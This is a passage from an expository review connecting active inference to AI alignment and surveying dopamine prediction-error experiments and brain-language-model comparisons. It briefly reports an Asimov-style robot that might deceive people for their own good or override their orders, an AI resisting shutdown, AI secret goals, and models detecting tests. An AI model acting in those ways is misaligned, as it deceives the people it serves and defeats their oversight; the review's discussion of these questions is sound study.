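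In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, compared active inference with expected utility maximisation in *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*. Expected utility theory describes a single agent with consistent goals, but does little to explain how such an agent could arise from parts that disagree. Active inference describes many interacting parts, but its account of goals is less clear. Ngo hoped to unite them in a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents with their own beliefs and goals. This is close to Kulveit's 2018 view. Ngo's essay is a plan for a theory and offers no new evidence about brains or AI systems.

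### Proposals from active inference researchers

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and colleagues (2024) use active inference to suggest how to align AI. They propose that an AI should learn each person's model of the world and act to fulfil the expectations in it. This model, they argue, already contains what the person wants, because expectations are preferences in active inference. They define a person's well-being as ln P(d) and harm as −ln P(d), where d is everything the person has observed and P(d) is the probability that the person's own model gives it.

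To illustrate the idea, Da Costa and colleagues sketch the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The robot would prefer futures in which people suffer little harm, as they define it, and would ask questions when it was unsure. It would learn to obey orders and protect itself only where this helped keep harm low. They acknowledge that such a robot might deceive people for their own good or override their orders, so they want to limit its powers until it understands people's interests better than people do. They say anything beyond toy examples is a long way off.

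If P is an ordinary forecast, the definition of well-being gives the wrong result for Kulveit's pessimist. The pessimist, who gives a bad day a probability of 0.9 and a good day 0.1, would score −0.11 on the bad day and −2.30 on the good one, so by this definition the robot should arrange bad days. Defenders can answer that P stands for how the person thinks things *should* go, but then the robot must separate people's hopes from their forecasts, which is the problem the definition was supposed to solve.

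In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Roman Leventov, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Kulveit, imagines AI systems that store their beliefs and goals explicitly and whose success depends only on those explicit beliefs. Such systems would have no incentive to develop secret goals. He leaves open whether anyone could design an environment in which this would stay true.

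The people who connected the two fields form a small network, and when they agree about agents, they are often developing the same theory together. Kulveit was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. Tomáš Gavenčiak, also at Charles University, commented on Kulveit's 2018 post and the 2023 paper, then co-wrote the alignment proposal with Friston and Lancelot Da Costa of the company VERSES. Tomasz Korbak wrote about Markov blankets and later about whether language models detect when they are being tested. Millidge, who had worked on the mathematics of the free energy principle, asked in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego* (December 2025) how human values might survive among many competing AI systems.

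### Byrnes against Leventov

Byrnes argued against the theory in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, and Leventov replied in March 2023 with *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, but he rejects the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the circuits that regulate the heart.

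Byrnes's first complaint is that the principle is a tautology. He grants that tautologies can be useful, and physicists can hardly avoid using Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each symmetry in the laws of physics. But he had never seen a specific claim about the brain that was easier to understand with the free energy principle than without it. Leventov responded with a 2022 experiment in which a dish of living neurons connected to the video game *Pong* seemed to learn within five minutes. The experimenters had used ideas from active inference to design the feedback. A commenter on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* thought the improvement looked very slight and could not see how to rule out an explanation based on reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the theory can suggest experiments, but not that it makes any specific claim about the brain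 easier to understand, as Byrnes had asked.

Byrnes also argued that a principle applying equally to bacteria and people is a bad starting point for explaining creativity or curiosity. Leventov replied that generality is an advantage for alignment, because nobody knows what design the first AGI will have. The reply is fair if the theory has consequences for every design.

The next two objections concern convenience. Thinking of a thermostat as a control system makes it easy to work out what happens if two thermostats must both call for heat, or if the heater can start only once an hour, while thinking of it as "predicting" a constant temperature makes this hard. Byrnes also asked readers to suppose that a lizard finds warm and cool spots by reinforcement learning, and saw no benefit in redescribing its rewards as predictions. Leventov answered that control theory works well for machines that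 people design, but is incomplete for brains and trained networks. He said that scientists must find out which algorithm best predicts the lizard's behaviour, and that active inference includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. But Byrnes had *stipulated* the lizard's algorithm, and if active inference can reproduce the predictions of reinforcement learning, the success of those predictions is no reason to prefer active inference.

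Byrnes's fifth point was that the word "prediction" covers too much. A weather computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, and a thermostat does not. Leventov complained that Byrnes had not defined his terms, although this contrast comes close to a definition. But Leventov also conceded that the free energy principle, in its recent form, is not by itself a theory of agency, because it is about what a system's states imply about the present. Active inference adds beliefs about the future, and Leventov thought that much of the literature "papers over" this step. He preferred to regard active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. If he is right, the physics supports active inference much less than its defenders suggest.

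Leventov responded to the sixth point, that some writers confuse learning within a lifetime with evolution, only by saying that good work on the subject had just begun to appear. The seventh point is that the brain needs different algorithms for learning to predict and learning to act, because a failed prediction shows the brain what it should have predicted, while a failed action doesn't show which other action would have worked. Leventov agreed that the two processes may be separate but wanted researchers to study the combined system as well, since animals perceive in order to act. The two positions are compatible, but Byrnes's point counts against the claim that a single mechanism handles both prediction and action.

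Leventov's own, more serious doubt was about active inference's assumption that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. He thought most agents couldn't. He called the theory "doomed" in its current form, though still useful in the way Newton's mechanics is.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues criticise the step from Pearl's Markov blankets to Friston's. They argue that Pearl's blanket is only an aid to the modeller, much as a contour line on a map helps the reader but doesn't stand for a thing in the landscape, as the mark for a river does. A modeller uses the blanket to identify which variables to consult, and it can change if the modeller chooses different variables. Friston and others treat it as a real boundary that an organism has and must maintain to stay alive.

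The soup simulation shows how much depends on the modeller's choices. Friston chose how many particles to count as the inside. He drew connections only for electrochemical influences, though the particles also pushed each other around. A different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different diagram. Bruineberg and colleagues allow the claim that organisms have real boundaries of this kind, but say it needs its own philosophical argument and cannot rely on the success of the mathematics. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) had already found problems in the original derivation and unacknowledged differences between it and later versions.

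The paper appeared with dozens of commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcomed the distinction between a blanket as a tool and a blanket as a real boundary, but saw a continuum between the two. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defended the realist reading. Others thought the criticism too mild. According to *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), Friston's blankets would not achieve what their supporters want even if everyone accepted them. Spector and Graham (2022) objected that the free energy principle does not identify the variables needed to understand a brain.

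Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the free energy principle is openly a map, a model of systems that themselves look as if they model their surroundings, so calling it a map is no criticism. This answers the charge that the theory confuses a model with reality, but it gives up the strongest reason for applying the theory to AI. If the Markov blanket is part of the modeller's description, finding one around a computer program does not show that the program is an agent in any sense that should worry or reassure anyone.

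### What the theory can say about AI

Leventov's essay accepts that almost anything with a boundary is formally an agent. This includes an organism's environment, whose own environment is the organism, and the succession of models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. He considers neural networks more interesting agents than rocks, and argues that such a broad definition frees researchers to ask how much planning, flexibility or self-awareness a system has. But researchers must then rely entirely on those differences of degree to tell a dangerous system from a harmless one.

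The free energy principle fits an AI that resists being switched off and one that accepts it equally well. It can describe the first as expecting to keep running and the second as expecting to stop when told. By Bayes' rule, the principle should therefore not change anyone's estimate of which kind developers will build. A particular active inference model does make predictions, but only after someone has specified what the system expects and prefers. Alignment researchers are trying to discover these facts about trained networks.

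Kulveit's hypothesis about feedback is more informative because an experiment could refute it. Researchers could train two copies of a language model on the same amount of text and let only one learn from the consequences of its own output. If he is right, that copy should become better at recognising its own writing and more inclined to steer what happens next, without being rewarded for either.

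## New tests of the dopamine and prediction theories, 2020 to 2026

Theories of dopamine are easier to refute than the free energy principle because researchers can test them against recordings from particular neurons. Since 2020, such recordings have supported one idea taken directly from game-playing AI and have also produced the most serious challenge so far to the theory that dopamine signals a reward prediction error.

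### Learning a range of outcomes

An ordinary TD learner predicts the average of its future rewards, so it predicts the same value for a guaranteed reward of 5 as for a coin toss between 0 and 10. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published distributional reinforcement learning, which learns how likely different outcomes are, and tested it on Atari games. Will Dabney and colleagues, also at DeepMind, applied a version of it to the brain in 2020.

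In that version, many learners each make their own prediction V of the same reward r. Each has one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones:

change in V = α⁺ × (r − V) if the reward is better than predicted

change in V = α⁻ × (r − V) if it is worse

In the coin toss, a learner's prediction settles where the average upward correction equals the average downward one, so that α⁺ × (10 − V) = α⁻ × V. A learner that reacts more strongly to good surprises ends up optimistic:

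| Learner | α⁺ : α⁻ | Prediction | Error if the reward is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 : 3 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
| Balanced | 1 : 1 | 5 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 3 : 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

If the reward is always 5, all three settle at 5, so the spread of their predictions shows how risky the situation is.

Dabney and colleagues derived three predictions about dopamine neurons. First, neurons should differ in which rewards they signal as better than expected, as the learners in the table do for a reward of 6. Second, they should differ in how strongly they respond to good surprises compared with bad ones. Third, the neurons that respond more strongly to good surprises should be the optimistic ones. All three predictions held in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made the recordings for earlier studies, so the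 theory could not have influenced data collection.

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for the same three patterns in two macaque monkeys choosing between pictures with different chances of reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, 41 of 213 neurons behaved as if they signalled reward prediction errors. For each of these neurons, the team found the chance of reward above which it fired more than its average. This threshold is higher for optimistic neurons.

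Because noise alone could make neurons look different, the team measured each neuron twice, in separate halves of the trials. The two measurements agreed moderately well (a correlation of 0.44). Measurements also agreed across different pictures with the same chances of reward (0.41), so the neurons were not just responding to the look of a picture. Neurons that responded more strongly to good outcomes than to bad ones tended to be more optimistic (also 0.41).

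In a second experiment the pictures' values kept changing, which let the team test whether neurons also *learn* at different rates from good and bad surprises. A model with both kinds of asymmetry predicted the neurons' firing better than three simpler models. The team found no reliable differences in optimism in two other parts of the prefrontal cortex, but those areas had few neurons that signalled errors, so that result is inconclusive.

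Distributional RL is a good example of a theory borrowed from machine learning that could have failed when tested in the brain. The differences between neurons might have been only noise, or a neuron's optimism might have been unrelated to how it responds to good and bad surprises. But the theory keeps the older one's central assumption that neurons compare a reward with a prediction and learn from the difference. Its success is therefore evidence against a single shared prediction, but much weaker evidence against theories that reject the comparison.

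### Looking back from the reward

One such theory comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals wait until something important happens, such as a reward, and then search their memory for what came before it. This takes less work than making a prediction after every sight and sound, because rewards are much rarer.

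Suppose an animal hears a bell 100 times and gets food 10 times, always just after a bell. Looking forward, the bell leads to food only 10 per cent of the time. Looking back, a bell came before the food every time. An animal that has learned the backward relation can work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(food after bell) = P(bell before food) × P(food) / P(bell) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

In this model, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining, either because it is important in itself or because it seems to cause something important. Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that this signal also reproduces the classic findings, including blocking. They argued that earlier experiments had tested dopamine only where the two theories make similar predictions, and designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ.

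In the simplest experiment, mice that had never been used in research received drops of sugar water at random, about 12 seconds apart. The first drops should be the most surprising, so a reward prediction error should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. Instead, the dopamine response rose with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn to like it. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, although an early drop should be more surprising.

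In another test, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after the start of a tone, and the experimenters then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. TD learning discounts later rewards, so the tone should have lost some of its value. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. When the experimenters stopped giving sugar, the tone still produced a dopamine response long after the mice had stopped licking.

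### Learning in a tenth of the trials

The same laboratory then tested how much an animal learns from each reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them sugar water shortly after it. Some mice waited about 60 seconds between trials and others about 600. The team counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick when it heard the tone, before the sugar water arrived.

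Mice with the short gap needed 94 trials on average, and mice with the long gap needed 8.8. Further groups waited 30, 300 or 3,600 seconds:

| Gap between trials | Trials needed | Total length of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of 30 to 600 seconds between trials, the total time the mice took to learn hardly varied. Removing nine out of ten trials did not change how soon they learned. The pattern did not hold when the gap was an hour, for which it predicted learning after 1.3 trials. Dopamine followed a similar rule. The tone began to produce a dopamine response after 36 trials with the 60-second gap and after 3.6 with the 600-second gap.

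Psychologists already knew that spacing helps both people and animals learn, but standard TD learning does not predict that ten times the gap will produce ten times the learning per trial. The modeller chooses the learning rate, and each pairing of tone and sugar corrects the prediction by that fraction of the error. If nothing happens between trials, the calculation is the same after one minute as after ten, so both groups should need the same number of trials, and the group with ten-minute gaps should take ten times as long.

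In the retrospective model, the rule follows from combining estimates, which makes sense only if they cover the same stretch of the past. An animal updates its estimate of how often the tone came before sugar only when sugar arrives, but it constantly updates its estimates of how common tones and sugar are. If sugar comes a tenth as often, each delivery must therefore count for ten times as much in the first estimate.

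Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day but a 60-second gap still learned slowly, so the advantage of long gaps did not come from having fewer rewards in a day. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their trials did not speed up learning. Extra tones without sugar during the long gaps did not slow learning. Drops of chocolate milk in those gaps slowed it only slightly, to 12 trials, although a rule based on all rewards predicted about 27. Learning speed depended mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

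The most surprising result was that mice needed fewer rewards to learn when some rewards were left out. With 60 seconds between trials, giving sugar after only half of the tones doubled the average time between rewards. The mice that learned on this schedule needed 45 rewards instead of 94, and heard about as many tones as mice rewarded after every tone. Two of the ten mice on this schedule never began to lick at the tone, though their dopamine neurons came to respond to it.

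Schultz and colleagues had seen dopamine neurons fire less when expected juice did not come. In standard TD learning, this drop should appear as soon as the tone has gained value. In these mice, however, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials but did not drop at a missing reward until about 107.

Changing the learning rate can repair the TD model. Burke and colleagues compared models using a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A TD model that assigned value to the time between trials scored 445.5, and the retrospective model scored 347.2. When they made the TD model's learning rate grow in proportion to the time between rewards, its score improved to 352.7. They consider this repair ad hoc because a TD learner updates its predictions at every moment, and nothing in TD learning implies such a rule. The repaired model also took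 somewhat longer to learn when the gaps were long. These scores are still much stronger evidence against the usual TD model than against TD models in general.

### The defence of TD learning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) had already defended TD learning with an experiment from Uchida's laboratory whose results the retrospective model explains poorly. Thirty mice learned that one odour, A, was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. On many other trials, nothing happened. The experimenters then added water to 75 per cent of those empty trials. One group got this water without warning, and another smelled a new odour, C, before it.

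In both groups, odour A now preceded only half of the drinks instead of all of them. A theory in which animals learn by looking back from the reward should therefore predict a similar loss of interest in odour A in both groups. Mice that got water without warning licked less at odour A, but mice that smelled odour C first kept licking as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but it fell less in the mice that smelled odour C.

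TD learning can explain the difference if the time between odours has a value. The error when odour A arrives is the value of the odour minus the value of the moment before. If these are 0.75 and 0.1, the error is 0.65. If water can come at any moment, the value of the moment before might rise to 0.4, which reduces the error to 0.35. When odour C always comes before the extra water, the mice have less reason to expect water between odours.

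However, the explanation works only with certain assumptions about how mice divide up time. A TD model that assigned no values between trials predicted no change in either group, and one that assumed perfect timing throughout the task predicted a drop in both. Qian and colleagues chose among such versions after seeing which fitted the data, much as Bayesian modellers choose a prior. Neural networks trained by TD learning give their choice some support, because they came to represent the task in a way similar to the best hand-built version.

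In January 2026, Namboodiri's laboratory tested some of these richer models in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the old observation that an animal stops responding to a tone that no longer leads to food, but relearns much faster than it first learned when the food returns, so some memory must have survived. The usual explanation is that the animal decides it is in a new situation and stores a second memory alongside the first. In the retrospective model, the animal updates its memory of what comes before food only when food arrives, so the memory stays unchanged while no food comes.

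This leads to an odd prediction. Food that arrives *without* the tone should erase the memory. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time, then changed the rules for different groups:

- One group heard only tone A, without sugar. When sugar returned, these mice relearned tone A within a few trials.
- Another group heard tone A without sugar, mixed with tone B and its sugar. These mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never did.
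- A third group heard only tone A without sugar for five days, then only tone B with sugar on later days. These mice also relearned tone A slowly.

The third group is the most informative because for five days it had exactly the same experience as the first group. If those mice had stored the original memory as part of an old situation, the later sugar should not have affected it. In another experiment, the team suppressed dopamine neurons whenever sugar came after tone B, and the memory of tone A survived. Several models based on reward prediction errors, including a TD-trained network of the same general kind as Qian's, could not reproduce the difference between the first two groups. One older model could, but it did not explain the effect of suppressing dopamine.

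Neither laboratory's experiment refutes the other's. A complete theory has to explain why extra rewards after another signal hardly affect what an animal has learned about an odour that still leads to water, yet erase its memory of a tone that no longer leads to sugar.

### How far TD learning can stretch

The dispute is partly about how much a theory can change before it becomes a different theory. In 2013, for example, researchers found that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. A prediction error should not rise this way, because nothing unexpected happens during the approach. Dudhabhate and Costa say a small change to the theory solves this problem, which is to assume that value rises more and more steeply as the animal gets closer, so that each step brings a slightly larger improvement than the last.

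The change alone does not explain when such ramps appear. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used tones that changed in pitch as the reward approached. They saw ramps when trials were about 8 seconds apart but not when they were about 55 seconds apart, as the retrospective model had predicted. When mice ran along a virtual corridor for sugar, ramps again appeared only if the gaps between trials were short.

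A deeper problem is Schultz and colleagues' assumption that the brain marks each moment after a cue with its own signal. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) point out that an animal cannot know in advance which sounds will matter, so its brain would need a ready-made chain of signals for every possible sound, long enough for any possible delay. They propose instead that the brain learns to mark time along with everything else. In their model, dopamine activity resembles a reward prediction error but is not one.

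Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve temporal-difference (TD) learning considerably or to abandon it. They think it can account for many of the findings that seem to conflict with it, for instance if different dopamine neurons learn about different kinds of reward. They are less hopeful that it can explain evidence that dopamine supports learning when there is no reward. They also observe that dopamine mostly behaves as simple TD learning predicts in tasks that a simple TD learner can solve, and that the discrepancies appear in other tasks. This helps explain why findings that supported the theory replicated so well for so long.

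### Errors about actions

Some dopamine neurons carry a prediction error unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied the tail of the striatum, its rear part, which helps mice respond to sounds. The mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the left or right port to get a reward.

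Dopamine in this region rose when a mouse turned to the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to rewards. The team proposed that it signals how unexpected the animal's own action is:

action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted it

If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.6 and the mouse turns left, which counts as 1, the error is 0.4. After practice the prediction might reach 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1. The dopamine response also shrank as the mice learned, even after the team accounted for changes in how the animals moved. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made for the same sound, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the response.

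The signal also affects learning. When the team stimulated dopamine release there as mice made a choice in response to a sound, the mice gradually became more likely to make the same choice when they heard that sound. Mice showed no preference for a place where they received the stimulation, so it did not act as a reward.

A system that only repeats its past actions cannot learn which ones are good. In the team's computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, one with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned faster. The animal first learns from reward what to do, and repetition then turns that behaviour into a habit. As the model predicted, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

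Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as loud noises. Greenstreet and colleagues saw this too, in the same mice, and suggest that different groups of neurons may be responsible. They do not dispute that dopamine elsewhere signals reward prediction errors, and their recordings from the front of the striatum fitted that theory. But their results rule out the claim that dopamine in general signals errors about reward.

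### Confidence in a plan

Supporters of active inference interpret the reward recordings differently. Friston and Parr argue that dopamine signals how confident an animal is in its current plan. They call this confidence "precision", a term they also use for the reliability of a prediction error. An unexpected reward suggests that the plan is working, so confidence rises, while a disappointing outcome lowers it. They acknowledge that in such cases their theory makes the same predictions as the reward theory.

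They offer two ways to tell the theories apart. Information that helps an animal choose should trigger dopamine release even if the information is not rewarding, and they cite studies in which it does. But TD learning can also predict this. If one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the animal does not know which, it can expect 0.5 by guessing. A light that shows the right lever raises the expected reward to 1, producing a TD error of +0.5 before any reward arrives. A better test would use information that increases confidence in a plan without increasing the expected reward.

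Their other evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, where medication that restores dopamine can make patients move more easily before they have had time to learn anything. This is a strong objection to the view that dopamine is only a teaching signal. It is weaker evidence for choosing between the two accounts of the short bursts, because dopamine could teach through those bursts and also help movement through its general level.

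A recording cannot favour either of two theories that predict it equally well. Suppose someone thinks the reward theory is twice as likely as the confidence theory, and both theories give a 90 per cent chance that the neurons will fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. After the burst is seen, the odds are 2 × 0.9 to 1 × 0.9, which is still two to one. A thousand such recordings would not change the odds. They would establish that the neurons respond to unexpected juice and rule out theories that predict otherwise, but they would not show what the brain does with the signal.

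The theories differ on what a dopamine burst signals. In one, the burst corrects an estimate of future reward. In Friston and Parr's, it represents confidence in a plan, and in the retrospective model it marks an event whose cause is worth finding. Inferring a particular learning algorithm from the 1997 recordings therefore requires further evidence from experiments like Burke's or Qian's, for which the theories predict different results.

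### Surprise or tiredness in the cortex

Predictive coding has a similar problem. Friston's 2005 theory explained the brain's larger response to an odd tone in a repeated series as a prediction error. But neurons tend to respond less to a tone as it repeats, which is called adaptation. A different tone reaches neurons that have not adapted, so it could produce a larger response even if the brain predicted nothing.

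Researchers can distinguish adaptation from prediction error by making a change predictable. An animal sees the sequence A, A, A, B until it expects the B, and then occasionally sees a fourth A instead. If the response reflects adaptation, it should be large for the B, which is new even though the animal expects it. If the response reflects prediction error, it should be large for the unexpected fourth A.

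In *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex* (2024), Jacob Westerberg and colleagues reported such an experiment with pictures, using recordings from many cortical areas of mice and monkeys. Neurons in the visual areas responded strongly to the expected change, as adaptation predicts. Responses to the unexpected picture appeared mainly in higher areas. In Rao and Ballard's network, errors arise at the lowest levels and travel up, so this is evidence against applying their scheme to vision in general.

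Other experiments do find effects of expectation in the primary visual cortex. Also in 2024, Shohei Furutachi and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual corridor where patterns appeared in a fixed order. When an unexpected pattern appeared, the neurons most selective for that pattern responded more strongly than usual. They amplified the pattern itself rather than signaling the difference between it and the expected one, which is what predictive coding requires. The mice had learned about the corridor by moving through it, which may help explain why expectation mattered more than in Westerberg's experiment.

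These results weaken the claim that cortical areas pass on only their prediction errors. Helmholtz's more general idea, that expectations shape perception, is compatible with both experiments.

### What alignment arguments need from the brain

Many alignment arguments need only the premise that rewards shape an animal's later behavior, and none of these results contradicts it. Mice learned from sugar in Burke's experiments, and in Jeong's experiments, sugar even controlled forgetting. Shard theory assumes little more than this about reinforcement, but it would have to account for Greenstreet's finding that repetition strengthens an action without any further reward. If that also happens in people, past rewards only partly explain a person's habits.

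Arguments that rely on a particular algorithm are more vulnerable to new findings about dopamine. *Human preferences as RL critic values* equates the dopamine signal with the change in predicted future reward. If distributional RL is right, that argument needs only a modest revision, replacing the critic's single estimate with a range of predictions. But if the retrospective model is right, the signal does not represent a change in predicted future reward, and the recordings do not show that the brain contains such a critic. People's preferences could still be learned, but the dopamine evidence would no longer explain how.

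Over most of the range that Burke and colleagues tested, mice given ten times as many rewards in the same period learned no more. A standard reinforcement learning program has no rule that produces this effect unless a programmer adds one, so the number of rewards a person needs to acquire a value is a poor guide to the number a machine needs. For the same reason, an AI system rewarded a million times does not necessarily form a far firmer habit than a child rewarded a few hundred times.

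Shard theory's corresponding premise about prediction, taken partly from predictive processing, is that brains learn by predicting their input. Furutachi's mice had learned what to expect, which supports the broad premise but does not show that they learned from errors passed between cortical areas. Language models also learn by prediction, without the circuit that Rao and Ballard described. Friston and Parr acknowledge that predictive coding has not yet been shown to work at scale for training artificial networks.

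## Comparing brains with trained networks, 2018 to 2026

Recordings from single neurons can test one part of a theory at a time. Researchers can also compare a whole trained network with a brain by giving both the same input and measuring how well the activity of one predicts that of the other. If networks that learn by predicting words closely match the brain's language areas, perhaps the brain learns by prediction too, whatever circuit it uses.

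The usual method is linear regression. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read a set of sentences, then run the same sentences through a language model and record the activity of its units. For each place in the brain, they fit a weighted sum:

predicted brain activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the activities of the model's units, and the w's are the weights that best fit the brain's responses to most of the sentences. The researchers use these weights to predict the brain's responses to the remaining sentences, then calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity.

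Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the same sentence produces a slightly different recording each time. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation that the noise allows, the "noise ceiling", and divide the model's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.32, a correlation of 0.16 gives a score of 50 per cent.

### Language models and language areas

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, scored 43 language models in this way on three sets of recordings. In the first, people read short passages in a scanner. In the second, people read sentences word by word while electrodes recorded directly from the brain. In the third, people in a scanner listened to stories about five minutes long. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, did best overall, scoring close to 100 per cent on the first two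 sets and 32 per cent on the stories.

The ceiling for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, so a model that scores 100 per cent on them accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the raw scans. The method treats the remaining variation as noise.

Schrimpf and colleagues focused on why some models scored higher than others. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar or whether two sentences mean the same thing, was not related to brain scores. They concluded that the brain's language system is itself "optimized for predictive processing". In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) recorded the brain activity of 102 people reading isolated sentences. They also found that models resembled the brain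 more closely the better they predicted words from context.

A correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation between models unexplained. Learning to predict also doesn't account for all of the match. When Schrimpf and colleagues gave the largest GPT-2 random weights, so that it had learned nothing, it still scored about 51 per cent on average. They suggested that the network's design already captures something about language. But engineers had kept the designs that predicted words well, so that task had partly shaped even the untrained model.

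In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for predictions in the brain more directly. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast from the words before it. People were right 28 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". Words that were easy for people to guess were mostly easy for GPT-2 too (a correlation of 0.79), and GPT-2's guess matched the most common human guess in 49 per cent of cases.

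Nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted for their treatment, then listened to the podcast without guessing. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by a list of 50 numbers that reflects its meaning, and used regression to predict the patients' brain activity from these numbers. The predictions were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity matched that word beforehand and the word the patients heard afterwards. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was also higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability.

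### Useful features or a predicting brain

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offered a different explanation. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn about grammar, topics, who "she" refers to and much else. A brain needs the same information to understand a sentence, whether or not it is predicting anything. Word prediction could then be one of many ways to discover features useful for language.

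They took 97 sets of features from language models, translation systems and other programs, and used each set to predict brain scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. They then compared these brain scores with three other measures of the same features:

| What the features are good for | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicting the other sets of features in general | 0.864 |
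| Predicting the features of an English-to-German translator | 0.780 |

General usefulness explained the brain scores at least as well as word prediction did. The last row is deliberately absurd. It would suggest, by the reasoning Schrimpf and colleagues applied to prediction, that the brain's language system exists to translate English into German, though none of the five people spoke fluent German.

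Antonello and Huth also compared the layers within GPT-2. The smallest version passes each word through 12 layers. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matched the brain best. Adding the last layer to the ninth did not improve predictions of brain activity anywhere in the cortex, which would be surprising if some part of the brain represented a guess about the next word.

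This is good evidence that brain scans do not reveal such guesses, but it does not show how the brain learned its features. GPT-2's ninth layer got its features from training on word prediction, and a brain could likewise learn by predicting and then mostly represent the grammar and meaning it learned in the process. Antonello and Huth consider this plausible, but object that a theory this loose would be hard to disprove. They say their results are not evidence against predictive coding, and conclude only that the match between language models and brains should not count in its favour.

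They are also sceptical of the activity that Goldstein and colleagues found before each word. In one passage of the podcast, a photographer throws down cookies to attract the animals he wants to photograph, and GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.82 that the next word is "monkeys". A listener who remembers that the story is about monkeys will have brain activity related to that word before hearing it. Goldstein and colleagues showed that the word immediately before could not explain their result, but ruling out everything the listener has understood so far is much harder. GPT-2's wrong guesses have the same problem, because they are also based on the earlier part of the story.

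Some evidence for prediction is older than these models. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard showed people sentences that ended strangely, such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", and found an extra electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after the odd word. *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, says that even simple models based on counts of short word sequences can predict this response. However, the response might reflect the difficulty of fitting an odd word into the sentence, even if people hadn't guessed what would come next.

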